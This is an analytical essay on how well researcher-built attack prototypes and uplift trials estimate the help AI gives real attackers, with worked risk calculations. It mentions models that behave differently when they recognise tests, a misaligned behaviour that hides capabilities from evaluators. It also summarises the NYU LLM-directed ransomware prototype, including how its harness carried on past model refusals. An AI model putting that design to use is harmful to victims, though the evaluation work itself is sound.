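# How well attacks built by researchers estimate the help AI gives real attackers

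## The question and the three kinds of evidence

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers and journalists noticed the result, although nobody had compared the chatbots with a search engine.

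The exercise belongs to a body of research that tries to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps people who want to do harm. Its main concerns include disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the systems studied are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers often judge the danger by building the attack, or part of it, and seeing whether it works. A successful demonstration does not by itself establish how much AI helps real attackers, and the missing search engine shows why.

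Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with a baseline of the best tools the attacker would otherwise use, such as a search engine or existing hacking tools. The MIT results don't show whether an hour of ordinary searching would have turned up the same four names, in which case the uplift on that task was zero, or nothing, in which case it was large. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which appeared the same month, called it an open question whether language models taught dual-use subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) any better than search engines did. It also gave reasons to think they could become better: a model can combine many sources, pitch an explanation to a beginner and raise a point the user did not know to ask about.

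Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is the performance of people working with the AI system, and H is the performance of people with conventional tools alone. If 10 per cent of one group complete a task with a search engine and 30 per cent of another complete it with a model, U is 3. The ratio lets readers compare studies that use different scoring systems, but it can mislead when the baseline is close to zero, as it may well be in a dangerous task. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 also gives a U of 3. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues take as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, though, the comparison group may just have missed the rare person who would have succeeded without the model.

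Estimates of uplift also depend heavily on what the model is compared with. The company Reflection AI used other AI models as the baseline when it assessed Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight). It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory task on paper, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives mean scores of 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, but the median in both groups was zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 per cent of that group's points. The company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The low scores lend this some support, since uplift cannot exceed what people achieved with the model. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial did not measure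 uplift over a search engine. It tested whether Beam adds danger when Kimi is already available, which is a reasonable question for a company to ask about a single release. Over a series of releases, this test could mislead, because each model might pass by being only slightly more capable than the last while the total gain over a search engine kept growing.

Attackers start from different baselines too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes lone actors as gaining mainly information and troubleshooting, while their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. States may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement could matter more for a team with specialists and advanced laboratories. The review recommends estimating uplift separately for each kind of user and warns against directly comparing figures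 from written tests with those from laboratory work.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort the evidence about a malicious use of a system by three questions: whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well it can do it (performance), and whether people use the system for it in the real world (observed use). The framework covers only the likelihood of misuse. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Goldstein worked, notes in its summary for policymakers that risk also depends on how severe the harm would be.

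A single success establishes plausibility, and sometimes weaker evidence is enough. For example, a model that can design harmless new chemicals could plausibly design harmful ones. The most common method is red-teaming, in which experts act as an adversary and try to get the system to do something dangerous. A prototype, which is a working attack or part of one that researchers build to show that AI can do it, is also evidence of plausibility. Its main advantage is that researchers can build it before a model's release, when the developer can still hold the model back, and usually faster than they can run an experiment on human participants. But a prototype that works once doesn't show how often it would work, what it would cost, or whether the attacker would have done just as well without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated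 people could do using ordinary web search.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and effort, so a team that fails may have elicited badly. Goldstein and Sastry mention a finding that models did better on a task when the prompt began with "Take a deep breath". Further training or additional software can also raise performance. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, under which assessors may count an attack as plausible if a model falls a little short of it and known enhancements could close the gap. AI companies may have the best elicitation techniques, but they also have some incentive not to look too hard for plausible attacks, because they have a product to bring to market.

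At the performance stage, researchers ask whether the system would be useful to an attacker. They can test it on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), model the attacker's costs, or run an experiment. The uplift trial is the experiment that measures added help most directly. It gives AI to a random subset of participants and compares them with participants who lack it. Vaccaro and colleagues want a further condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Other experiments take place in the field. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could fake a wave of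 public feeling. A prototype can also provide evidence about performance if its builders record its success rate and cost and compare them with those of a sensible alternative.

In cybersecurity, the sensible comparison for a model depends on the threat. Goldstein and Sastry would compare it with human experts if the fear is that it will conduct attacks by itself, and with existing fuzzing software if the fear is that it will be good at fuzzing. Fuzzing means bombarding a program with inputs until one exposes a flaw.

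However well they design a performance study, researchers cannot run the most informative experiment, which would give the system to real threat actors (people or groups that carry out or plan attacks). Goldstein and Sastry point out that nobody can ethically equip the Internet Research Agency, a Russian-backed propaganda organisation, with a new model to see what it does. Researchers instead study volunteers and safe substitute tasks, and must extrapolate from the results to threat actors, who may have other motives, more time, and a version of the model without its guardrails.

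Observed use is what AI companies, platforms, security firms, journalists or courts have reported attackers doing with AI. It doesn't require guessing what a threat actor would want. Goldstein and Sastry look for what AI is used for, who uses it and how often, and any of these can overturn an earlier assessment. For example, testers might worry that terrorists will ask a model to design a new chemical weapon, then find that the terrorists use it to decide when and where to carry out a conventional attack.

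Such records miss many cases because attackers hide. If the undetected cases differ systematically from the rest, perhaps because more careful people carried them out, the records give a distorted picture of the whole. A company can monitor requests that reach its own servers, but a developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Even a visible request may be hard to judge, since a paragraph of political opinion looks much the same whether a student or a propagandist asked for it. The records also become outdated, because attackers who ignored one generation of models may use the next.

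Goldstein and Sastry do not expect assessors to follow the stages in order, and a real-world misuse can prompt a new round of red-teaming. They concede that the framework reduces uncertainty only about misuses somebody has thought of. They also concede that they wrote it mainly with human users in mind, a limitation that matters more now that some prototypes run with little human direction.

### Mirror-imaging

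Every assessment that researchers make before the attackers have acted shares one source of error, mirror-imaging. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes this as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would in the same circumstances. Heuer based the book on articles he wrote for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency between 1978 and 1986.

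Goldstein and Sastry apply the idea to technology with a case from the 1980s. US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would break into American networks. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide evidence of their crimes, including child sexual abuse material. Goldstein and Sastry cite no source for the episode, so it illustrates the point but doesn't prove it. The analysts correctly expected misuse but misjudged who would misuse the technology and for what purpose. Red-teamers can make the same mistake, because they build a prototype around their own idea of what an attacker would want, and they are usually skilled, patient and interested in what is technically new.

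Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to underestimate a threat, as it did in Heuer's examples. In 1977 many American analysts dismissed signs of a nuclear test site in South Africa, reasoning that the country had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. India's nuclear tests in 1998 came as a surprise, partly because analysts had assumed that fear of US economic sanctions would deter the new government. Heuer grants that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have no alternative to mirror-imaging, but he advises against putting much confidence in the result.

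### What rests on the estimate

Goldstein and Sastry name three disputes driven largely by fears of misuse: how freely developers should give access to their models, how heavily governments should regulate them, and whether to halt the development of more capable ones. Developers already base safeguards on estimates of how much their models would help attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic technical education who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not determined that the model required those protections. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company had run trials graded by biosecurity experts and found performance with the new model "significantly greater" than with Google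 search or earlier models. If an estimate is too high, developers withhold useful help from biologists and security engineers. If it is too low, they release a dangerous tool, and they cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### How to read a randomised trial

If researchers let volunteers choose whether to use a model, and those who chose it did better, the model may have helped them, or they may have been more able or more motivated to begin with. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model, so ability, motivation and all other qualities of the participants, including those nobody thought to measure, tend to even out between the groups. Any remaining difference in how well the groups do is due to either the model or chance.

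A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result is because of chance. In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 50 people with only a search engine complete a task, compared with 15 of 50 people with a search engine and a model. The success rates are 20 and 30 per cent, a gain of 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −7 to +27 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain. The result is compatible with a model that slightly hinders people or one that more than doubles their success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 15 points. Some trials instead report a credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions.

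The first imaginary trial would be published as "no significant difference" because its interval includes zero. Readers often take that phrase to mean that the model is safe, which is a mistake when the same interval includes a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming safety show that the whole plausible range lies below a limit fixed in advance. They also want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and offer a U of 5 as an example. That is a generous limit, since a trial designed to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss a twofold one.

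Methodologists disagree about how strong evidence must be to count as a finding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) would accept a new causal claim only if a result at least as strong would occur by chance less than 5 times in 1,000 when AI had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the customary 5 in 100, arguing that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. For a given number of participants, the stricter rule produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Both ask researchers to publish the effect size with its uncertainty interval, so readers can apply whichever standard they prefer.

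A randomised trial also needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants may use a chatbot at home. If the model helps, AI use in the comparison group narrows the difference between the groups, so the trial underestimates the uplift. Random assignment also makes the groups similar to each other, but not to real attackers such as a terrorist cell or a ransomware gang.

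## From a working attack to an estimate of uplift

A working prototype shows that an attack, or one part of it, is possible. To estimate how much harm AI would add, researchers also need to know how often attackers would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply these three quantities for each type of attack:

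H = N × P × h

H is the expected harm in a year, N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. Uplift is the change in H when attackers have AI:

Uplift = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

AI might raise any of the three terms by letting criminals attack more victims, succeed more often or take on richer targets. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divide N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, since AI could attract newcomers as well as speed up existing criminals. A prototype usually provides evidence about P, and often about only one part of it.

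An attack with several steps achieves end-to-end success only if the attacker completes every step, so P is a product too:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing that step for an attacker who has completed the earlier ones. With this definition, the formula holds even when the steps affect one another. The estimate goes wrong if researchers test a step in isolation and use the result as p. For example, an attacker who set off an alarm on the way in is less likely to complete the next step than a researcher who starts there.

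### A worked example

Suppose an attack has five steps. AI raises the chance of success at one of them from 20 to 80 per cent, and the other four succeed 30 per cent of the time with or without AI. Researchers who build a prototype of the improved step, and supply the other four themselves, see a gain of 60 percentage points. An attacker has to get through all five:

Without AI: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16 per cent

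With AI: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 per cent

The end-to-end gain is just under half a percentage point, less than a hundredth of what the researchers saw. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues call U is still 4, because the four unchanged steps multiply the success rates with and without AI by the same factor, which cancels out. The prototype therefore gives the right ratio but greatly overstates the gain. The unchanged steps are also bottlenecks, meaning that they limit how many attacks succeed whatever happens elsewhere. The chance of getting through all four is 0.81 per cent, so even an AI that never failed at the fifth step could not lift the total above that.

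Raising the success rate by half a percentage point matters little to someone who attacks once, but over 10,000 attempts it raises the expected number of successes from 16 to 65. The full effect is larger if the attacker could not have afforded that many attempts without AI. An attacker limited to 100 attempts would have expected 0.16 successes, so nearly all of the 65 would be due to AI, an increase of about 400 times. A prototype run against a single target would miss the hundredfold increase in attempts.

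The result also depends on the 20 per cent success rate without AI. Many attackers can buy a ready-made tool, and if that tool succeeds 60 per cent of the time, AI raises the success rate by only 20 percentage points at that step and 0.16 points end to end. The table compares these two attackers with a skilled group that has the same tool but completes each of the other steps 80 per cent of the time.

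| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good tool (20% to 80% at the improved step) | 0.16% | 0.65% | 4.0 | 49 |
| Ready-made tool (60% to 80%) | 0.49% | 0.65% | 1.3 | 16 |
| Ready-made tool, skilled at the other steps | 24.6% | 32.8% | 1.3 | 819 |

The last two attackers get the same help from the same AI, but the skilled group gains about 50 times as many successes. A prototype of the improved step would look the same in both cases.

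Alternative routes also shrink the gain from AI. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can enter a network either by phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message) or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one to work. Suppose exploiting the flaw works 60 per cent of the time and AI raises the success rate of phishing from 20 to 80 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in rises from 68 to 92 per cent, a gain of 24 percentage points compared with 60 for phishing alone.

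Testing a prototype of one step can also miss a large effect. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the five steps by half, researchers testing the first would see it go from 20 to 30 per cent, which does not look alarming. The chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise 7.6-fold, nearly twice the increase from quadrupling the chance of success at a single step.

### Why prototypes might mislead

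A prototype may overestimate uplift for several plausible reasons. These are hypotheses, and measuring the size of their effects requires evidence from real attacks.

The people who build prototypes are often experts, who quietly solve problems that would stop an ordinary criminal. In the example, this raises the 30 per cent to 80. Expertise can also push the estimate down, because an expert might have managed the task without AI, while a beginner would not. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on whether the researchers represent what the attacker could do without AI or only carry out the steps that AI does not help with.

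Researchers also choose their targets. They may set up a machine with a known flaw, while a criminal has to find one. The machine may have nobody defending it, so a noisy attack that a company's security staff would have stopped runs to the end. Researchers don't need to earn money or escape arrest, so their attacks can skip whole steps. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues model, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and only about 30 per cent of victims pay after a technically successful attack. A prototype that stops after locking the files leaves out the payment step, which usually fails. AI may not help much with that step, since payment depends largely on the victim's backups, insurance and finances.

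Selective publication could add a further bias. If ten teams try to automate an attack and only the one that succeeds writes a paper, readers see a success rate of 100 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. A team that reports all its own failures still cannot correct for the failures of teams that published nothing.

Other factors lower the estimate. Researchers can't ethically defraud thousands of strangers to see how many fall for a scam, so they test on volunteers or stop early, and they may not learn how well the attack would scale. They may also have less money than a criminal group or a government. Anterola and colleagues report that AI hacking performance on a simulated company network improved by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance showed no sign of levelling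 off, so a larger budget might have improved it further.

Weak elicitation has the same effect and is becoming harder to rule out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A poor result might then reflect how the model behaves when tested rather than the limit of what it can do.

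Results from prototypes also go out of date quickly. A complete takeover of the simulated network requires 32 steps, and no model released before April 2026 had achieved it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all ten attempts. Of the two models released in April that succeeded, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. A team that ran its experiment in February and published in the summer would have reported no successes, even though newer models had already succeeded.

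Finally, researchers can only build the attacks they think of, and mirror-imaging makes some uses of AI hard to see. Uplift for a new kind of attack is also hard to calculate, because there is no baseline. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. If amateurs currently never attack a certain kind of industrial plant, the number of attempts without AI is zero, so the method has no baseline to multiply.

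These errors need not cancel out. A prototype might overstate the chance of success tenfold but leave out a hundredfold increase in attempts. The overall estimate would then be ten times too low, even though every criticism of the prototype's unrealistic setting is correct.

### Whether attackers would adopt it

One way to correct an estimate based on a prototype is to ask whether the step the prototype improves was holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers too often treat a model's success on a hacking task as direct evidence of danger. Their main example is phishing. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, and a model looks attractive to criminals because it is cheap, easy to use and fluent. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing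 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses.

One of the two explanations that Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer for what they describe as low adoption of AI is that writing emails was never the bottleneck. If losing a supply of free web addresses sharply cut the number of attacks, addresses probably limited phishing more than the quality of the writing did, and better emails would change little.

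The second is that researchers tested the wrong thing. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a more convincing email could be a disadvantage. Suppose it doubles the number of replies, but all the extra ones come from people who grow wary and don't pay. The chance of payment after a reply halves, so the scammer earns the same for more work, but an experiment that counted only replies would record a U of 2.

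Neither explanation is proven. The figures count attacks that people reported or detected, and give little information about how many messages a model wrote or how much each victim lost. Criminals could have switched to AI without changing the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that adoption might just be gradual, in which case the early figures would not predict later ones well.

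Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose judging a capability by how likely attackers are to adopt it and how much harm they could then do. Adoption depends on whether AI cuts costs, allows attacks on many victims at once, lowers the skill required or helps to evade defences. To try this out, they wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask during an operation, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90 per cent of the requests, and between 33 and 55 per cent of their answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques for people who already had some knowledge and did not allow a dramatic increase in scale.

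Those models are now far behind the best available, and the rating was a judgement without a number. The test also did not compare them with a search engine, although the paper calls for comparisons with existing tools. The paper's more lasting contribution is to treat adoption as something to estimate, since a capability that no attacker has reason to use adds nothing to N. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede the main objection, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threats, so broad testing may give early warning. They reply that researchers still have to choose where to focus their effort.

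### Costs and bottlenecks

Google DeepMind has tried to find the steps in an attack where AI would matter most by looking at what attackers spend. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of work that used to require months of effort or rare expertise. They want to track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, and they compare this to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

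The basket draws on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued from over 20 countries, and on records of ordinary attacks. It contains seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The records of AI use help against mirror-imaging because they show what people tried to do with AI, but not how much it helped. One criterion for choosing the seven types was that AI seemed likely to benefit them, so the basket is not a neutral sample of cybercrime.

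To estimate the costs, ten of Google's offensive security experts studied 13 famous attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware. They estimated how many days of work and how much money a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The team converted days into dollars at $500,000 a year and called any phase that took at least 10 per cent of the total a bottleneck. This definition is looser than the one in the worked example, because a phase can be expensive without being likely to fail.

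Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious software and other materials, took about 36 per cent of the cost on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, took about 19 per cent, and installing the software on the victim's system took about 3 per cent. These shares limit how much AI can save. If AI made weaponisation free and money were the attacker's only constraint, the same budget would pay for 1.56 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). Making installation free would pay for only 3 per cent more, so even a prototype that automated installation flawlessly might have almost no effect on how many attacks criminals could afford.

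The estimates are rough because only one or two experts initially estimated the cost of each attack, and a single case could dominate an average. The final phase, when attackers carry out their goal, cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The team also chose attacks with exceptionally high impact and estimated what they would cost a Google employee, whose costs may differ a lot from those of a small criminal group.

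Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for avoiding detection, at 40 per cent, and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6 per cent. The team concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion applies to a model that later ones have long overtaken. The team also measured how many challenges the model solved but not how many days of work it would save an attacker, so estimating the time saved from these results still requires judgement.

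### Putting numbers on the whole chain

The most ambitious correction is to estimate every term in the harm formula. Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing every step, and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it.

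Their ransomware scenario, for example, concerns criminal groups of about ten people that break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in the companies' internet-facing software. The table gives the main estimates for this scenario without AI.

| Quantity | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
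| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code once inside | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Six more steps can fail, most with a likely success rate above 80 per cent. Multiplying all the most likely values gives a roughly 6 per cent chance that an attack works technically and a 2 per cent chance that it ends in a payment. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then collect about 38 ransoms a year. If AI raised the chance of getting in from 60 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, they would collect about 58. This is only a sketch, because the product of the most likely values is not the average outcome when the ranges are lopsided. Murray and colleagues instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the whole of each range, and look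 at the spread of results.

Much of the baseline is guesswork because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues based their figure of 200 attempts on three estimates: 150, from the amount of work a team of ten could handle; 350, from the number of past successes; and 400, from how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated. They gave the most weight to the first. Two of the three estimates assume a technical success rate of about 10 per cent, which is higher than the product of their own most likely values. They did not use a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022 because it would mean each criminal made about 500 attempts a day.

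The effect of AI is even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues used model scores on two benchmarks, Cybench, which uses hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They asked experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into numbers. The study used a form of the Delphi method, in which the experts gave estimates separately, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers. The nuclear industry has long used similar methods for accidents that are too rare to estimate from past counts.

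The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the team multiplied these estimates together to get the total increase in risk, the human experts' total was in some cases more than ten times as large.

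According to the results, the best AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, and they may be right. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, so part of the apparent reduction is an artefact of the method. No single term accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit it. If they are right, cheap AI will not automatically increase attempts a hundredfold.

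Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve their own methods in response. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimate, while the simulated experts' caution may lower it. Expert judgement could also reintroduce the error that the method is meant to remove. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely discussed failure. A striking prototype in the news might likewise raise their estimates without giving them any information about bottlenecks or baselines.

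Estimates for newer AI still involve guesswork. By July 2026, when Anterola and colleagues published their own model, AI systems could solve about 93 per cent of Cybench, so it no longer distinguished well between them. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of a full attack chain in two ways. Multiplying the estimated chances of success in each phase gave 8.4 per cent, while counting Mythos Preview's complete runs on the simulated network gave 60 per cent, about seven times as much. Some of the gap may arise because the phase estimates come from a ransomware scenario, while the simulation covers taking over a network, with the means of entry fixed beforehand. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a criminal would achieve.

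They base their estimate of total harm on global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that access to a model like Mythos Preview would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of the level of a public release to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, or $13 billion if current damage is only $100 billion. Both figures are far above $1 billion, so uncertainty about current damage does not change the broad conclusion. However, the conclusion still depends on success rates and attack volumes that the team chose as illustrations.

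*Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that cyberattacks are among the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. Biology offers much less evidence. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the baseline. They also describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who begin with a hypothetical result, such as AI enabling an extra 10 per cent of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimate how much more likely a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic. A developer could use this estimate to interpret the result if a trial produced it. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biology but found too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

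## Prototype cyberattacks

In August 2025 a team at New York University (NYU) published a prototype of ransomware that a language model directs by itself once the ransomware is inside a victim's computer. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) call it the first ransomware attack that a model has run with no human operator. The prototype covers the middle of the ransomware chain that Murray and colleagues modelled, but not the break-in or the payment.

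### Ransomware 3.0

The NYU program contains written instructions instead of the harmful code that ordinary ransomware carries. It sends these instructions to a language model one task at a time and runs the code that the model writes in reply. The attack has four phases. First, the model writes code to identify the computer and list the user's files. Second, it picks out the files that look sensitive and tries to read them. Third, it chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files and writes the code to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note.

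Raz and colleagues tested the program on a Windows personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. For each run, they planted a new set of 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones such as tax returns, access keys or staff records. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each task succeeded, based on about ten runs per figure.

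| Task | Larger model: PC | Server | Controller | Smaller model: PC | Server | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the computer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| List the files | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pick out sensitive files | 100 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Read their contents | 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Choose the type of attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
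| Steal (PC), encrypt (server) or destroy (controller) | 70 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Raz and colleagues report success rates for single tasks but not for complete runs. The smaller model scored 100 per cent on four of the seven tasks on the personal computer, but if the tasks were independent, it would have completed all seven in about 32 per cent of runs.

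The larger model did badly at reading files because it often refused to open private documents. A refusal didn't stop the attack. In one run that the team recorded in detail, the program still encrypted the files, though the ransom note was no longer personal. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Its encryption code ran in eight of ten attempts on the server, which the table lists as successes, but it followed the intended method correctly in only one of the eight. Most of the errors were small enough for an attacker to work around. In rare cases, such errors could leave the encryption weak or the files impossible to recover, and victims have little reason to pay a gang that can't restore their files.

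The scores for finding sensitive files should also be read with care. Raz and colleagues define success as finding all ten planted files, yet they give the larger model 100 per cent on the controller, where it found 48 per cent of them on average, so they must have applied a looser standard. Across all three machines, the larger model found 69 per cent of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63 per cent. Ordinary ransomware that encrypts everything it can reach would have encrypted all ten, though with more disk activity for a defender to notice.

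People contributed more to the attack than the phrase "without human involvement" in the paper's abstract suggests. The team divided the attack into tasks, wrote the instructions for each and gave the model an outline of the encryption method. It limited the choice of attack to three options and decided in advance which was right for each machine. It also added automatic checks that let the model correct its code, and a ready-made upload routine in case the model's own version failed. An attacker would have to do this work only once and could then sell the tool, so the need for it limits who can build such a tool more than who can use one.

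A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues estimate would cost $0.70 at the rates for GPT-5, a commercial model. They used open-weight models instead of GPT-5, partly because commercial providers block such requests and suspend accounts. An attacker using an open-weight model would not pay that fee but would need hardware to run the model. Neither expense includes the cost of getting into the victim's computer.

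Raz and colleagues at NYU assumed that the program was already running on the victim's machine and could contact the model. They left out gaining higher privileges, evading security software, spreading to other machines, negotiating and collecting payment. No defender tried to stop the attack. In the one run they recorded in detail, they found few of the usual signs of ransomware, such as bursts of disk writing, which suggests that some detection methods would be less effective. Murray and colleagues' most likely estimates imply that an attack that has to get in, spread and collect payment would earn a ransom at most 12 per cent of the time, even if everything the NYU team automated worked perfectly.

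The study has no baseline, because Raz and colleagues did not run conventional ransomware on the same machines or ask a human operator to attack them. Their background section describes a market in which criminals rent finished ransomware, with one supplier, LockBit, behind 44 per cent of incidents in 2022. The uplift from AI at the encryption step could be zero or negative compared with a rented tool that reliably encrypts files.

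Raz and colleagues claim two advantages for using a model. It writes different code each time, so scanners that look for known code may miss the program, and a gang that needs no operator could profitably attack smaller victims. The experiment confirmed that the code varied. It did not measure the quantities that would change the expected harm, which are how often security products would catch the program and how many more victims a gang could handle.

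### How the prototype became PromptLock

During final testing, the NYU team uploaded its program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus products and shares the files with security companies. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team did not clearly mark the file as academic work. Analysts at the security company ESET found the program, named it PromptLock and announced it on 26 August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

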